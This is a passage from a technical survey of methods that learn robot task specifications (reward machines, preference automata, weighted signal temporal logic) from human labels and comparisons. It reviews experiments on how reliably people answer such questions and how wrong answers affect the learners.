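The curve comes from tests in which a program found counterexamples by an exact method. Hsiung and colleagues also tested a teacher that checks each proposed machine on random traces and approves it if they reveal no error. With this teacher, REMAP tended to make many more comparisons. As the teacher checked more traces, the share of runs that ended with the correct machine approached 100% for all 14 tasks.

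Hsiung and colleagues prove how many traces are enough for such a check. For an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the first check takes 74 random traces and the sixth takes 144. A check can stop early if it finds an error, but the final one has to run to the end. Under REMAP's assumption, an owner could judge each trace by comparing it with one known to be bad, but this would not reduce the number of traces needed.

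The benchmark also shows how hard it is for experts to write down a task. In six of the CraftWorld tasks, the original reward machines let the agent do two things in either order but were ambiguous about what should follow if it did both in the same step. Hsiung and colleagues had to add states for these cases before they could use the machines as targets.

### Adding up a whole round

REMAP's teacher also has preferences that would be strange for a person thinking about rewards. It compares traces only by their last output, so with the delivery robot's reward machine it must prefer p;d to p;d;p;d;p. The second trace contains twice as many deliveries but ends with a pickup, which has a reward of 0. Most owners would presumably judge the whole round.

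The same three researchers later called this preference model "simplistic". In *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024) present a successor, Quintic, that can learn from preferences over sums, discounted sums or products of the outputs along a trace. If the outputs are summed, the robot earns 1 on p;d and 2 on p;d;p;d;p, so the teacher prefers the longer round.

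In REMAP, a tie between two traces means that their last outputs are equal, so the learner can replace two variables with one. If the teacher adds up outputs instead, a tie is ambiguous because it shows only that the totals are equal, and 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1. The learner then has to guess which outputs are equal and go back when a guess leads to a contradiction. Quintic searches through all the possibilities, so it always finds the smallest correct machine, but Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that this search takes a lot of computation.

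Totals also do not determine what is acceptable. Doubling every reward leaves all comparisons between sums unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards, let alone the total at which a round becomes good enough. Quintic gets numerical information from equivalence queries, in which the teacher either gives the exact value of the counterexample (the stronger version) or says only that the proposed value is wrong (the weaker version). The weaker version seems more realistic because few owners could state the exact value of a delivery round, but each such answer rules out only one value.

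Another option is to specify beforehand which behaviour is acceptable. In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues use a version of L* to learn strategies for games from preferences together with safety rules in temporal logic. One part of the system searches for changes to the current strategy that the teacher would prefer. Another corrects the source of the preferences whenever the strategy breaks a safety rule. Preferences are then needed only to choose among safe strategies, but somebody still has to write the safety rules.

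### Goals that nobody can rank

Reward machines also cannot represent an owner who answers "cannot compare", because rewards are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Rahmani and Fu point out that most methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback share this limitation, since they assume that people can rank all outcomes.

The preference automaton has states and a table of transitions, like a DFA, but each state has a rank instead of being accepting or not. A separate diagram shows which ranks are better than others, and may leave some pairs unordered. To compare two traces, we run the automaton on each and look up the ranks of the states where they end. The traces are equally good if their ranks are the same, and cannot be compared if their ranks differ and the diagram does not order them.

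The preferences of the pollinating robot's supervisor give four ranks:

- A: tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower.
- B: two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.
- C: only tulips.
- D: no flowers, or only daisies, or only orchids.

Rank A is the best and D the worst. B and C lie between them and can't be compared with each other. The automaton needs more states than there are ranks. A visit to orchids raises the rank from D to B if only daisies have been visited before, but changes nothing if only orchids have. So "only daisies" and "only orchids" need separate states even though both have rank D.

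Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a preference automaton with at most a given number of states fits a set of comparisons. They reduce from the same problem for DFAs. Given some good and some bad traces, we can treat all the good ones as equal, all the bad ones as equal, and every good one as better than every bad one. A preference automaton that fits these comparisons is then a DFA that separates the good traces from the bad. REMAP assumes these same preferences for a two-output machine, so replacing labels with such comparisons does not make it easier to find the smallest machine.

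### Learning an ordering from given comparisons

Unlike REMAP, Rahmani and Fu's learner does not choose its questions. It receives a fixed set of comparisons and works in four stages:

1. It puts traces into the same group if a chain of ties connects them.
2. It orders the groups according to the strict preferences, including those that follow from others.
3. It arranges the traces in a tree by their shared beginnings. Each trace in the sample gets its group as its rank, and the other points in the tree have no rank yet.
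4. It tries to merge points in the tree, starting with the shortest histories, and rejects a merge if it would give one state two different ranks.

For instance, the learner might try to merge the initial state with the state reached by visiting tulips. Visiting daisies would then lead to the same state from either one. But visiting only daisies has rank D, and visiting tulips and then daisies has rank A, so the learner does not merge the two states if the sample contains both traces.

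The method runs in polynomial time, which is consistent with the hardness result because the method is guaranteed to find the right automaton only if the sample is characteristic. A characteristic sample meets four conditions. Its traces must cover every transition of the true automaton, and at least one must end in each state. For each pair of states that the learner might wrongly merge, the sample must include a continuation after which their ranks differ. The comparisons must also be enough to work out how any two traces in the sample relate.

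Rahmani and Fu tested this on the pollinating robot with random traces. They compared each trace with either a third or half of the others, and used ten samples of each size. The table shows how many of each ten led to the correct automaton.

| Traces in sample | Compared with a third | Compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
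| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

All three successes with 100 traces and a third of the comparisons would have been hard to predict, because none of those ten samples was characteristic. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. With a third of the comparisons, the results also get worse from 200 to 300 traces, which is surprising at first. With 300 or more traces, every sample that was not characteristic failed the last condition, which concerns working out how the traces relate. This is probably because few random traces visit only tulips, so a sample may contain no chain of ties that connects them all, and the learner then treats them as several different goals.

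These are large numbers of comparisons for such a simple set of preferences. With 200 traces, each compared with half of the others, a supervisor would answer at least about 10,000 questions. A learner that chose its questions could need far fewer. Once it had one example of each rank, it could place any new trace with at most four comparisons, or about 800 for 200 traces. It would also not need most of those traces. Rahmani and Fu leave the choice of questions to future work, and their learner has to start over whenever it receives a new answer.

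A preference automaton has no accepting states, so the robot can learn from it what to aim for but not what is good enough. Once the ordering is known, though, adding this information takes little effort. If the supervisor's verdicts are consistent with the ordering, only six sets of ranks could be the acceptable ones: none, A alone, A with B, A with C, all except D, or all four. Three labels are always enough to identify the right set. For example, if the supervisor accepts a round that visits daisies and then orchids but rejects one that visits only tulips, those two labels show that A and B are acceptable and C and D are not.

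## How can preferences grade behaviours that all meet a specification?

Unlike a preference automaton, weighted signal temporal logic (weighted STL) separates acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones. An expert writes the rule that separates them in advance, and people's comparisons only affect how the learner ranks the behaviours that follow it.

### Measuring the margin

Suppose the delivery robot must always stay at least one metre from the stairs and at least one metre from people. In STL this is G(s ≥ 1) ∧ G(h ≥ 1), where s and h are the two distances in metres. We can calculate the robustness of a round from the parts of the formula:

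- At each moment, s ≥ 1 has the value s − 1.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in its time window, and F takes the largest.

If the result is positive, the round satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the round violates it. Zero could mean either.

In round A, the robot stays at least three metres from the stairs and two metres from people, so its margins are 2 and 1. In round B, it stays at least two metres from the stairs and four metres from people, so its margins are 1 and 3. Both rounds have a robustness of 1, although an owner might easily prefer one of them.

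### What the weights do

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) attached positive weights to the parts of a formula so that it could express such preferences. The weights change a signal's score but not whether the formula accepts it. Later work on learning the weights uses a simple version that multiplies each margin by its weight. The score of a round is then min(w₁·r₁, w₂·r₂), where r₁ is the margin from the stairs and r₂ the margin from people.

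| Weights (stairs, people) | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | min(1, 3) = 1 | tie |
| 2, 1 | min(4, 1) = 1 | min(2, 3) = 2 | B |
| 1, 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | min(1, 6) = 1 | A |

Doubling the weight on the stairs favours B, the round that goes closer to the stairs. The score is the smaller of the two weighted margins, and a larger weight increases the margin from the stairs, so the margin from people is more likely to determine the score. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues warn in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* that this makes the size of a weight hard to interpret.

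The original version avoids the problem by scaling the weights to add up to one and multiplying each satisfied part of an "and" by one minus its weight. Weights of 2 and 1 then become multipliers of 1/3 and 2/3, and the same weights now favour A, which scores 2/3 against B's 1/3.

Weights can also apply to moments in time. If the robot must reach the charger within ten minutes, ordinary robustness gives an early and a late arrival the same score when their margins are equal. Weights that decrease over the ten minutes give the early arrival a higher score.

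### Why a violation cannot win

Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign, so the smallest or largest of several values has the same sign with or without the weights. This holds at every level of the formula. A round that violates the rule can therefore never score higher than one that satisfies it.

Suppose that in round C the robot stays ten metres from the stairs but comes within half a metre of a person. Its margins are 9 and −0.5, so its score is −0.5·w₂, which is negative for any positive w₂. A reward learned from human comparisons can still rank C above A and B if it only adds up weighted features. With equal weights, the sums are 3 for A, 4 for B and 8.5 for C. More comparisons might correct the weights, but they aren't guaranteed to.

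The guarantee limits which preferences the learner can represent. For example, a driver may sometimes prefer a rolling stop to the full stop that the law requires (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024, first posted in 2023). No weights can reproduce this preference, so the learner ignores it and fits as many of the other answers as it can. Given three legal stops and one rolling stop, it can produce at most 6 of the 24 possible rankings.

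The guarantee is also less useful when every available behaviour breaks the rule. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car whose lane is blocked, so it must either drive through the blocked area or leave its lane. Both options have negative scores, and the weights determine which scores higher.

Weights learned from comparisons between acceptable behaviours could lead to the wrong choice here. For instance, if an owner prefers B to A because B stays further from people, the learner might settle on weights of 2 for the stairs and 1 for people. If the robot then has to come half a metre too close to either the stairs or a person, the scores are −1 for the stairs and −0.5 for the person, so it would choose to crowd the person. The original version uses different multipliers and does not reverse the priorities in this way.

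### Learning the weights from drivers

Karagulle and colleagues' learner starts with a formula for a traffic rule and a set of pairs in which a person has chosen the better drive. It searches for weights that give the chosen drive the higher score in as many pairs as possible. In the 2024 study, they compared a gradient method, which improves the weights in small steps, with trying 1,000 random sets of weights. Random sampling was much faster and at least as accurate.

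The rule that speed must equal zero at a full stop has a robustness of at most zero, so every legal stop would score exactly zero whatever the weights. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replaced the speed condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving. The other parts of the formula then rank the legal stops.

The researchers tested the method in a pilot study with eight participants for each of two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Each participant compared 50 pairs of drives, all of them legal. The researchers trained the learner on 35 of the pairs and tested its predictions on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

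| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient method | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The last two methods are standard ways to learn from comparisons and have no safety guarantee. The Bradley–Terry model gives each drive a score and assumes that people choose more predictably when the scores are further apart. The support vector machine is a classifier that predicts which drive in a pair a person will prefer. With so few participants, the small differences between the methods mean little, but the safety guarantee did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

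A second test used 100 pairs in which only one of the two drives obeyed the stop-sign rule. After training on one participant's comparisons of legal drives, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the legal drive higher in 40% of these pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, both worse than guessing. Weighted STL is guaranteed to rank the legal drive higher, and it did so in every pair. When the training data also included 50 pairs with one illegal drive, the Bradley–Terry model improved to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%.

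This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of weighted STL, because only weighted STL uses the formula to rule out illegal drives. A Bradley–Terry model that first checked each drive against the formula would also have scored 100%. The advantage of weighted STL is that it combines the rule and the preferences in a single formula, which existing planning software can use to generate new behaviour.

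### Asking fewer questions

The participants' experience suggested that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming, so Karagulle and colleagues developed a version that chooses its questions:

1. The learner samples many possible settings of the weights and treats them as equally likely.
2. For each setting, it calculates how likely a person with those weights would be to choose each drive in a pair. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the weighted robustness as the score.
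3. It asks about the pair whose answer it expects to be most informative.
4. It updates the probabilities and repeats the process until one setting has a probability of at least 99% or it runs out of questions.

In simulations with error-free answers, this took a median of 10 questions, compared with about 25 when the learner chose pairs at random.

Eleven people then tried it in a driving simulator on two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 drives for each. After at most 12 questions per scenario, the learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of the answers to three further questions. Agreement on the further questions was 86% when the learner had reached its confidence threshold.

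These figures are encouraging for so few questions, but the further questions were probably easier than average. Each compared the learner's highest-ranked drive with another drive, and in one of the three the other drive was its lowest-ranked. Guessing would also have been right about half the time.

### Finding the best weights

Random sampling may miss the weights that fit the most answers. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Solvers for such problems can prove that a solution is optimal.

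Nested operators are difficult because the learner has to multiply their unknown weights. Logarithms turn these products into sums, but they are defined only for positive numbers, and parts of a formula can have negative values even when the whole formula is satisfied. The method therefore first removes every part whose sign differs from that of the whole formula.

For example, suppose a signal must be between 0 and 5 at some time from step 3 to step 5, and its values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2. The score is the largest weighted margin, so the learner can drop the negative margin, which can never determine the score. The other two are positive, so the learner can take their logarithms. If the signal violates the whole formula, the learner keeps only the negative parts and uses their absolute values.

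In a simulated test, a robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding an unsafe area. The learner received five comparisons, then the same five with one answer reversed, then all five reversed. Each set of answers led to a different route. The method therefore responds to small changes in the answers, so a single mistaken answer can also change the route.

The larger test used results from the Formula 1 race at Monza. The formula had five parts, for laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The learner searched for weights that reproduced the finishing order in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then predicted the order in 2025. The table shows the percentage of pairs of cars placed in the correct order. For random sampling, it shows the average over many runs.

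| Formula and cars included | Random sampling, training / test | Mixed-integer program, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| All five parts, finishers only | 86.7 / 82.5 | 92.9 / 81.7 |
| All five parts, all cars | 81.2 / 78.8 | 85.3 / 85.3 |
| No lap times, finishers only | 86.7 / 82.5 | 93.9 / 81.7 |
| No lap times, all cars | 81.3 / 78.9 | 90.2 / 64.7 |

The mixed-integer program always fitted the training races better, but it predicted the 2025 race better in only one of the four cases. In the last row it did much worse, which Karagulle and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also stopped the solver after four hours, so even the training results may not be optimal. The test used finishing orders instead of human preferences, so it shows how well the method fits rankings but not how well it captures what people want.

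### Rankings that no weights can produce

These experiments assume that some setting of the weights can represent a person's ranking. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) find in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* that this assumption can fail even for very simple formulas.

Karagulle and colleagues consider a rule with two parts and four behaviours, whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. As this ratio rises, each of the six pairs of behaviours changes order once, so at most seven of the 24 rankings are possible. They list seven, but with these margins two pairs change order at the same ratio, which leaves six. For example, no choice of weights ranks the first behaviour highest and the fourth second.

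Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible. The new formula accepts the same behaviours, but each copy has its own weights and the score is the higher of the two results. Joining the copies with "and" allows no new rankings in this example, because the score is still the smallest of the weighted margins. An engineer can therefore sometimes make a formula represent preferences better without changing which behaviours it accepts.

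Karagulle and colleagues tested whether the weights in the formula for the robot that visits one of two regions and then a third could produce every ranking of 12 similar routes. The test did not confirm that they could, but it doesn't rule out any ranking, because some formulas that can produce every ranking also fail the test. The same formula can produce every ranking of some set of 45 signals, though a real robot might not be able to follow those signals.

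Another limitation is that a round with larger margins in every part and at every moment never scores lower. If round D has margins of 3 and 2, it scores higher than round A whatever the weights, even if the owner finds the wider detours irritating. Adding a requirement that every sensible round meets, such as staying within 20 metres of people, can help because its margin shrinks as the robot moves away. In the simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues similarly added acceleration limits that any reasonable drive would meet, to give the learner more weights to adjust.

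### Errors in the given rule

None of these methods discovers the rule itself, whereas Roy and Huang's learner tries to do so from acceptability judgements. If the weights fit a person's answers badly, the formula may be wrong, the person may have answered inconsistently, or the formula may be unable to express their ranking.

The simulator study shows how easily a formula can differ from the intended rule. At the crossing, the car was supposed to stop before the stop sign and keep a safe distance from the pedestrian. The formula required the car to stay at least two metres from the pedestrian and to be stationary for a short time at some point. It did not specify where the car had to stop relative to the sign, so a car that stopped after passing the sign could satisfy it. That drive would count as safe under the guarantee, and a passenger who liked it could teach the car to prefer it.

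A formula can also be too strict. Under one participant's learned weights, a drive ranked fourth out of 17, but adding a little random noise to the recording made it violate the formula and fall to last place. Karagulle and colleagues present this as evidence that the method responds to safety violations. But the formula requires a speed of exactly zero, so an imperfect speed sensor could also make a legal stop violate the formula and rank last.

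## Can people answer these questions reliably?

Most of the learners described so far got their answers from a program, which, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or misread recordings. The case for preference queries depends on which kind of question people answer better. Shah and colleagues write that people are "relatively bad at answering membership queries" and do better with comparisons, but none of the three studies they cite for this had participants judge whether a behaviour was acceptable.

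### The studies behind the claim

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, in which the person steered the arm with a keyboard, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants preferred the second system and thought its robot did the task better (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not rate it as easier to use (p = 0.297). Several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison, and one found the comparison questions tricky to understand.

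Palan and colleagues say that preferences are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Shah and colleagues misquote them as comparing preferences with membership queries. Palan and colleagues made the original claim to explain their design, and their user study did not count wrong answers.

In the second study, *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, Phelps and colleagues (2015) blurred one chest radiograph to make ten versions and asked readers to judge their sharpness. Agreement with the true sharpness, where 1 is perfect, was 1.0 for pairwise comparison, 0.83 for ratings on a ten-point scale, and 0.99 for ranked ratings, presumably the same ratings used only for their order. The readers therefore seem to have judged the order correctly and lost accuracy mainly when turning it into numbers. Giving them reference images raised agreement for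 the ten-point ratings to 0.91.

*Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton et al., 2021) studied first impressions of faces in 73 children aged five or six and 72 adults. Some participants rated the trustworthiness of 30 faces on a five-point scale. The others saw five faces at a time and picked the most and least trustworthy. Everyone repeated the task in a second session, and those who picked faces agreed with their own earlier answers more than those who gave ratings did (effect sizes of 0.54 for children and 0.58 for adults). But the adults' average scores were more reliable with ratings (0.98) than with picks (0.95).

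This design favours picking because each face appeared in five sets but received only one rating per session. The picking score therefore pools several judgements, and would be more consistent even if a single choice were no more reliable than a single rating. The study measures consistency rather than accuracy, because there is no correct answer to how trustworthy a face looks.

Two of the three studies thus suggest that relative judgements can work better than numerical scales. Labels may share some of the scales' problems, since an owner who labels recordings all afternoon could become stricter or more lenient. But the owner has to keep only one boundary consistent, between acceptable and unacceptable, rather than the nine in a ten-point scale.

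### Labels against comparisons

A direct test found nearly the opposite. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people to train simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes labelling clips of one to two seconds as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave 14.03 labels a minute but only 8.7 preferences. In a questionnaire, they described comparing as more demanding and said they felt less secure doing it, but they liked the two methods equally.

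The robots that learned from labels performed about as well as the others or better, although one of the seven running robots trained on labels did very badly. White and colleagues did not measure how often individual answers were wrong, so their study is better evidence about effort than about accuracy.

At these speeds, a label takes about 4.3 seconds and a comparison 6.9, so a label takes about 0.62 times as long as a comparison. In Shah and colleagues' Tomita tests, the lowest ratio at which comparisons broke even was 1.3, so at 0.62 they would have increased the total time for all seven languages. Longer recordings would probably put comparisons at a greater disadvantage, since each one requires watching two recordings. On the other hand, "good" and "bad" may be easier to apply to a running robot than "acceptable" is to a delivery round chosen because two rules classify it differently.

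Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still describes the greater ease of comparisons as an assumption. But two user studies show that the effort depends on how a system presents its questions:

- In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared robot movements and rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from one to seven. They gave 6 to the pairs chosen by the new method, and 4.5 and 5 to those chosen by two others.
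- In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people who could compare whole groups of behaviours gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than people who compared pairs. In seven of ten sessions, the resulting robot was also better.

If White and colleagues' participants had sped up by as much, they would have given about 16 preferences a minute, slightly more than the 14 labels a minute they gave. The tasks were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better interface could reverse the result.

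In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) propose using both kinds of answer to find the best items in a large pool. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings first separate the good items from the bad, and comparisons then rank the good ones. They tested this only in simulation. A specification learner instead needs to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so comparing two excellent rounds gives it very little information.

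### What people go by when they compare

Shah and colleagues also assume that nobody prefers an unacceptable behaviour to an acceptable one. They did not test this with people, and there are reasons to doubt it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. In some comparisons, most preferred the lower-scoring clip even though the interface showed both scores, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

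An owner might similarly prefer a robot that moves smoothly through the house but doesn't deliver the parcel over one that delivers it but bumps into the furniture. The learner would then discard the owner's real rule.

Training may help people answer more reliably. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), participants learned to compare clips in a particular way before giving their preferences. Some learned to compare the total reward in each clip, and they applied this even in an unfamiliar setting. Others learned to compare regret, which is roughly how far a behaviour falls short of the best one possible. This training worked only in the setting where they had practised, probably because learning the method and a new setting together was too tiring.

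A similar lesson for the robot's owner would be "never prefer a failed round to a successful one". But to follow it, the owner has to decide which rounds failed, and could just as well have labelled the rounds instead of comparing them.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

The most relevant evidence on labels comes from Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, pick, is for people who ask a language model to write something formal and cannot tell whether the result is right. It works in three steps:

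1. The user describes the rule in words, and the model writes several candidates, usually about four.
2. The tool finds examples on which the candidates disagree and shows them two at a time. The user accepts or rejects each one, or answers "unsure".
3. A candidate drops out after two answers that contradict it. The process ends when one sufficiently supported candidate remains, or none.

The questions are therefore membership queries, even though they come in pairs. Prasad and colleagues show two examples together because research on learning suggests that contrast helps people notice details. They did not test whether pairs work better than single examples.

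They ran experiments on three formal languages, with 50 online participants per condition, all with some programming experience. In the first two experiments, a control group chose directly from the list of candidates and could answer that none was right. The other two groups used pick, one with the candidates visible and one without. The first experiment used regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. The second used access policies, which determine who may do what with a document or a computer. The table shows the percentage of participants who got each problem right.

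| Problem | Chose from the list | pick, candidates visible | pick, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a "b" in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times of day | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates (no candidate is right) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Policy for grading | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Policy for servers and firewalls | 46 | 60 | 64 |

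Accuracy with pick averaged 64–70% for regular expressions and 65–67% for policies, against 40% and 44% for the control groups. The difference was statistically significant for both pick groups on the first problem, the dates and the accounting policy, and for one of the two groups on times and grading. Showing participants the candidates made no significant difference.

The first problem shows how examples help. In the control group, 19 of the 50 participants chose a pattern that looks right but matches only words of even length. A single example of odd length reveals the mistake. Experienced participants made such errors too, since none of the 13 in the control group who regularly used regular expressions solved both this problem and the dates problem.

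For the dates, every candidate was wrong, and pick users rejected them all far more often than the control group did (70% and 66% against 26%). This is encouraging, because a learner given only wrong candidates should fail visibly. But a careless pick user can also eliminate every candidate by accident. In the policy experiment, where a correct candidate was always available, pick users were two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with none, so some of the success on the dates may be due to mistakes. Prasad and colleagues point out that having no policy is still safer than having a subtly wrong one.

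### How people did on temporal logic

The third experiment was on LTL. Participants judged sequences of red, green and blue lights, each ending in a loop that repeats for ever, and never saw a formula. The three rules were:

- Red is on in exactly one state.
- Red is on for zero or more states, then turns off and stays off.
- Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later.

The last rule has the same form as H2, which requires a delivery at or after every pickup. The wrong candidates were formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same rules in two earlier studies. Those people served as the comparison group.

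Across all three rules, the pick users ended with the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). The trained participants had written a correct formula in 43.3% of attempts in one study and 44.0% in the other. The difference was significant only for the first rule, where the pick users did better.

Novices matched trained people, but the novices had an easier task. The trained participants had to write a formula, while the pick users only had to choose one from a list of three, seven or nine that always included the right one. The pick users still failed in 44% of attempts, even though each rule fit into one sentence.

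Participants who found the right formula also gave more answers than an ideal teacher would need to. They gave a median of 8, 16 and 14 answers to choose among three, seven and nine candidates, whereas repeated halving needs at most two, three and four error-free answers. Much of the difference is by design, because the study version of pick required four accepted examples in favour of a candidate before selecting it.

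In early trials, a single contradicting answer removed a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two contradicting answers reduced this by an average of 27%. Roy and Huang's learner makes no such allowance for mistakes. An owner who is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would give all 16 labels in a typical run correctly only 44% of the time.

### What makes a trace hard to judge

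Prasad and colleagues argue that an example should be small and self-contained. They find that two or three states are enough to separate even large LTL formulas, so a complicated rule doesn't necessarily require long recordings. They left out database queries because a query's result makes sense only alongside the database, and participants in an earlier study struggled to judge such results even when the databases were small. A delivery round can have the same problem, since whether it was right to leave a parcel in the hall may depend on who was at home, which the recording does not show.

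An example that is informative for the learner can also confuse the person. Prasad and colleagues mention the date 10-10-2012, which may separate two candidates perfectly but doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. The date 22-04-2012 does, so pick also prompts the language model for examples that people will find meaningful. A recording of the robot delivering a parcel it never picked up is similarly confusing. The owner might reject it as a malfunction, even though H2, the rule they have in mind, accepts it.

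Some pairs of candidates differ only in odd cases. The regular expressions a* and a+ differ only on the empty text, and H2 and H4 differ only on idle rounds. Such pairs offer few different examples to ask about, so pick has to work with fewer contradicting answers. The learner then depends on a judgement about a case that the owner may never have considered. Sometimes there is no settled answer. Prasad and colleagues give the example of listing the countries of North America, where people disagree about the Caribbean. Their "unsure" button allows for this, but Roy and Huang's membership queries accept only yes or no.

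The owner may also judge something that the propositions leave out. Suppose the robot picks up a parcel, scrapes the wall and delivers it. The owner says no because of the wall, but the learner records only that p;d is unacceptable and removes all four readings of the delivery instruction. The experiment with coloured lights could not produce this error, because it showed only the lights. Real recordings show much more, so 56% may be too high for them.

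Recordings seem to be an adequate substitute for a live robot. According to *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which studies assistive robots for people with paralysis, earlier research found that people give similar feedback on a video and in person if the task is fairly simple. Comparisons add up quickly, though. In the same study, it took 153 to cover every pair of settings in seven situations.

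### The cost of showing only what can happen

Asking only about behaviours that the robot's surroundings allow, as Roy and Huang do in their simulated environments, avoids impossible recordings, but the learner then cannot separate rules that differ only on impossible behaviours. In their taxi world, the same possible trips satisfy "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver", because a delivery requires an earlier pickup. These rules are H1 and H3 with a passenger instead of a parcel. The difference between them is harmless until the surroundings change. If somebody starts loading the delivery robot by hand, a round with a delivery and no pickup satisfies H1 but violates H3, and the owner has never been asked about such a round.

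Behaviours that are possible in an environment can also be much longer. On free traces, sequences of at most four steps settled most of Roy and Huang's comparisons between formulas. In the environments, they looked for acceptable behaviours that would show that a hint about the rule was wrong. Some wrong hints had no such behaviour, and for the others the behaviours took 14 to 26 steps. An owner would find these longer behaviours more realistic but would have to pay attention for longer.

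Mistakes are also harder to find in the environments than on free traces. Roy and Huang took the wrong formulas from runs that compared only three rivals at a time, and tested those formulas on random behaviours. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that went undetected were wrong on at most 0.2% of random behaviours, but a robot that plans to satisfy a formula does not act at random, and it may choose exactly the behaviour that the formula wrongly allows.

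### Which learners have faced real people

| Learner | Questions | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and Huang | labels, hints | a program |
| Shah and colleagues | labels, comparisons, equivalence queries | a program |
| Camacho and McIlraith | equivalence queries | a program |
| Linard and Tumova (STL) | labels, equivalence queries | the system under test |
| REMAP | comparisons, equivalence queries | a program |
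| Rahmani and Fu | a fixed set of comparisons | a program |
| LtlTalk | labels, after a command and a demonstration | no reported study with people |
| Karagulle and colleagues (weighted STL) | comparisons | 8 people per scenario, later 11 in a driving simulator |
| pick | labels | 50 people per condition |

Both methods tested with people started from formulas that someone else had supplied. Karagulle and colleagues' participants adjusted the weights in an engineer's traffic rule, and users of pick chose from a short list. None of these experiments used people's answers to find a temporal formula among the thousands or millions that Roy and Huang's learner searches.

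## What happens when answers are wrong or come from a language model?

A single wrong label makes Roy and Huang's learner permanently delete the target. If an owner is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all 16 labels in a typical run are correct only about 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

One remedy is to ask each question five times and take the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, this cuts a 20% error rate to about 5.8% and a 10% rate to about 0.9%. The owner with the 10% error rate then has an 87% chance of getting all 16 verdicts right, but must answer 80 questions.

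Voting over repeated answers only helps with mistakes that vary, such as those of a distracted owner who will probably answer correctly next time. If an owner always overlooks the second pickup in p;d;p, they will give the same wrong answer all five times, and the majority answer will be wrong too.

### Finding answers that contradict one another

A learner could check for contradictions instead, but it may never find one if it asks very few questions. For example, two questions are enough to choose among the four readings of "it should deliver what it picks up", and every possible pair of answers fits one of those readings. A wrong answer therefore leads to the wrong reading without causing a contradiction.

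By asking extra questions, the learner can detect a mistake without being able to tell which answer is wrong. Suppose the owner's rule is H1 (the robot makes a delivery at some point) and the learner asks about p;d;p, d, an idle step and d;p. If the owner wrongly rejects p;d;p, the four answers fit none of the readings. But H1 and H4 each disagree with only one answer, so the learner cannot tell which of them is right.

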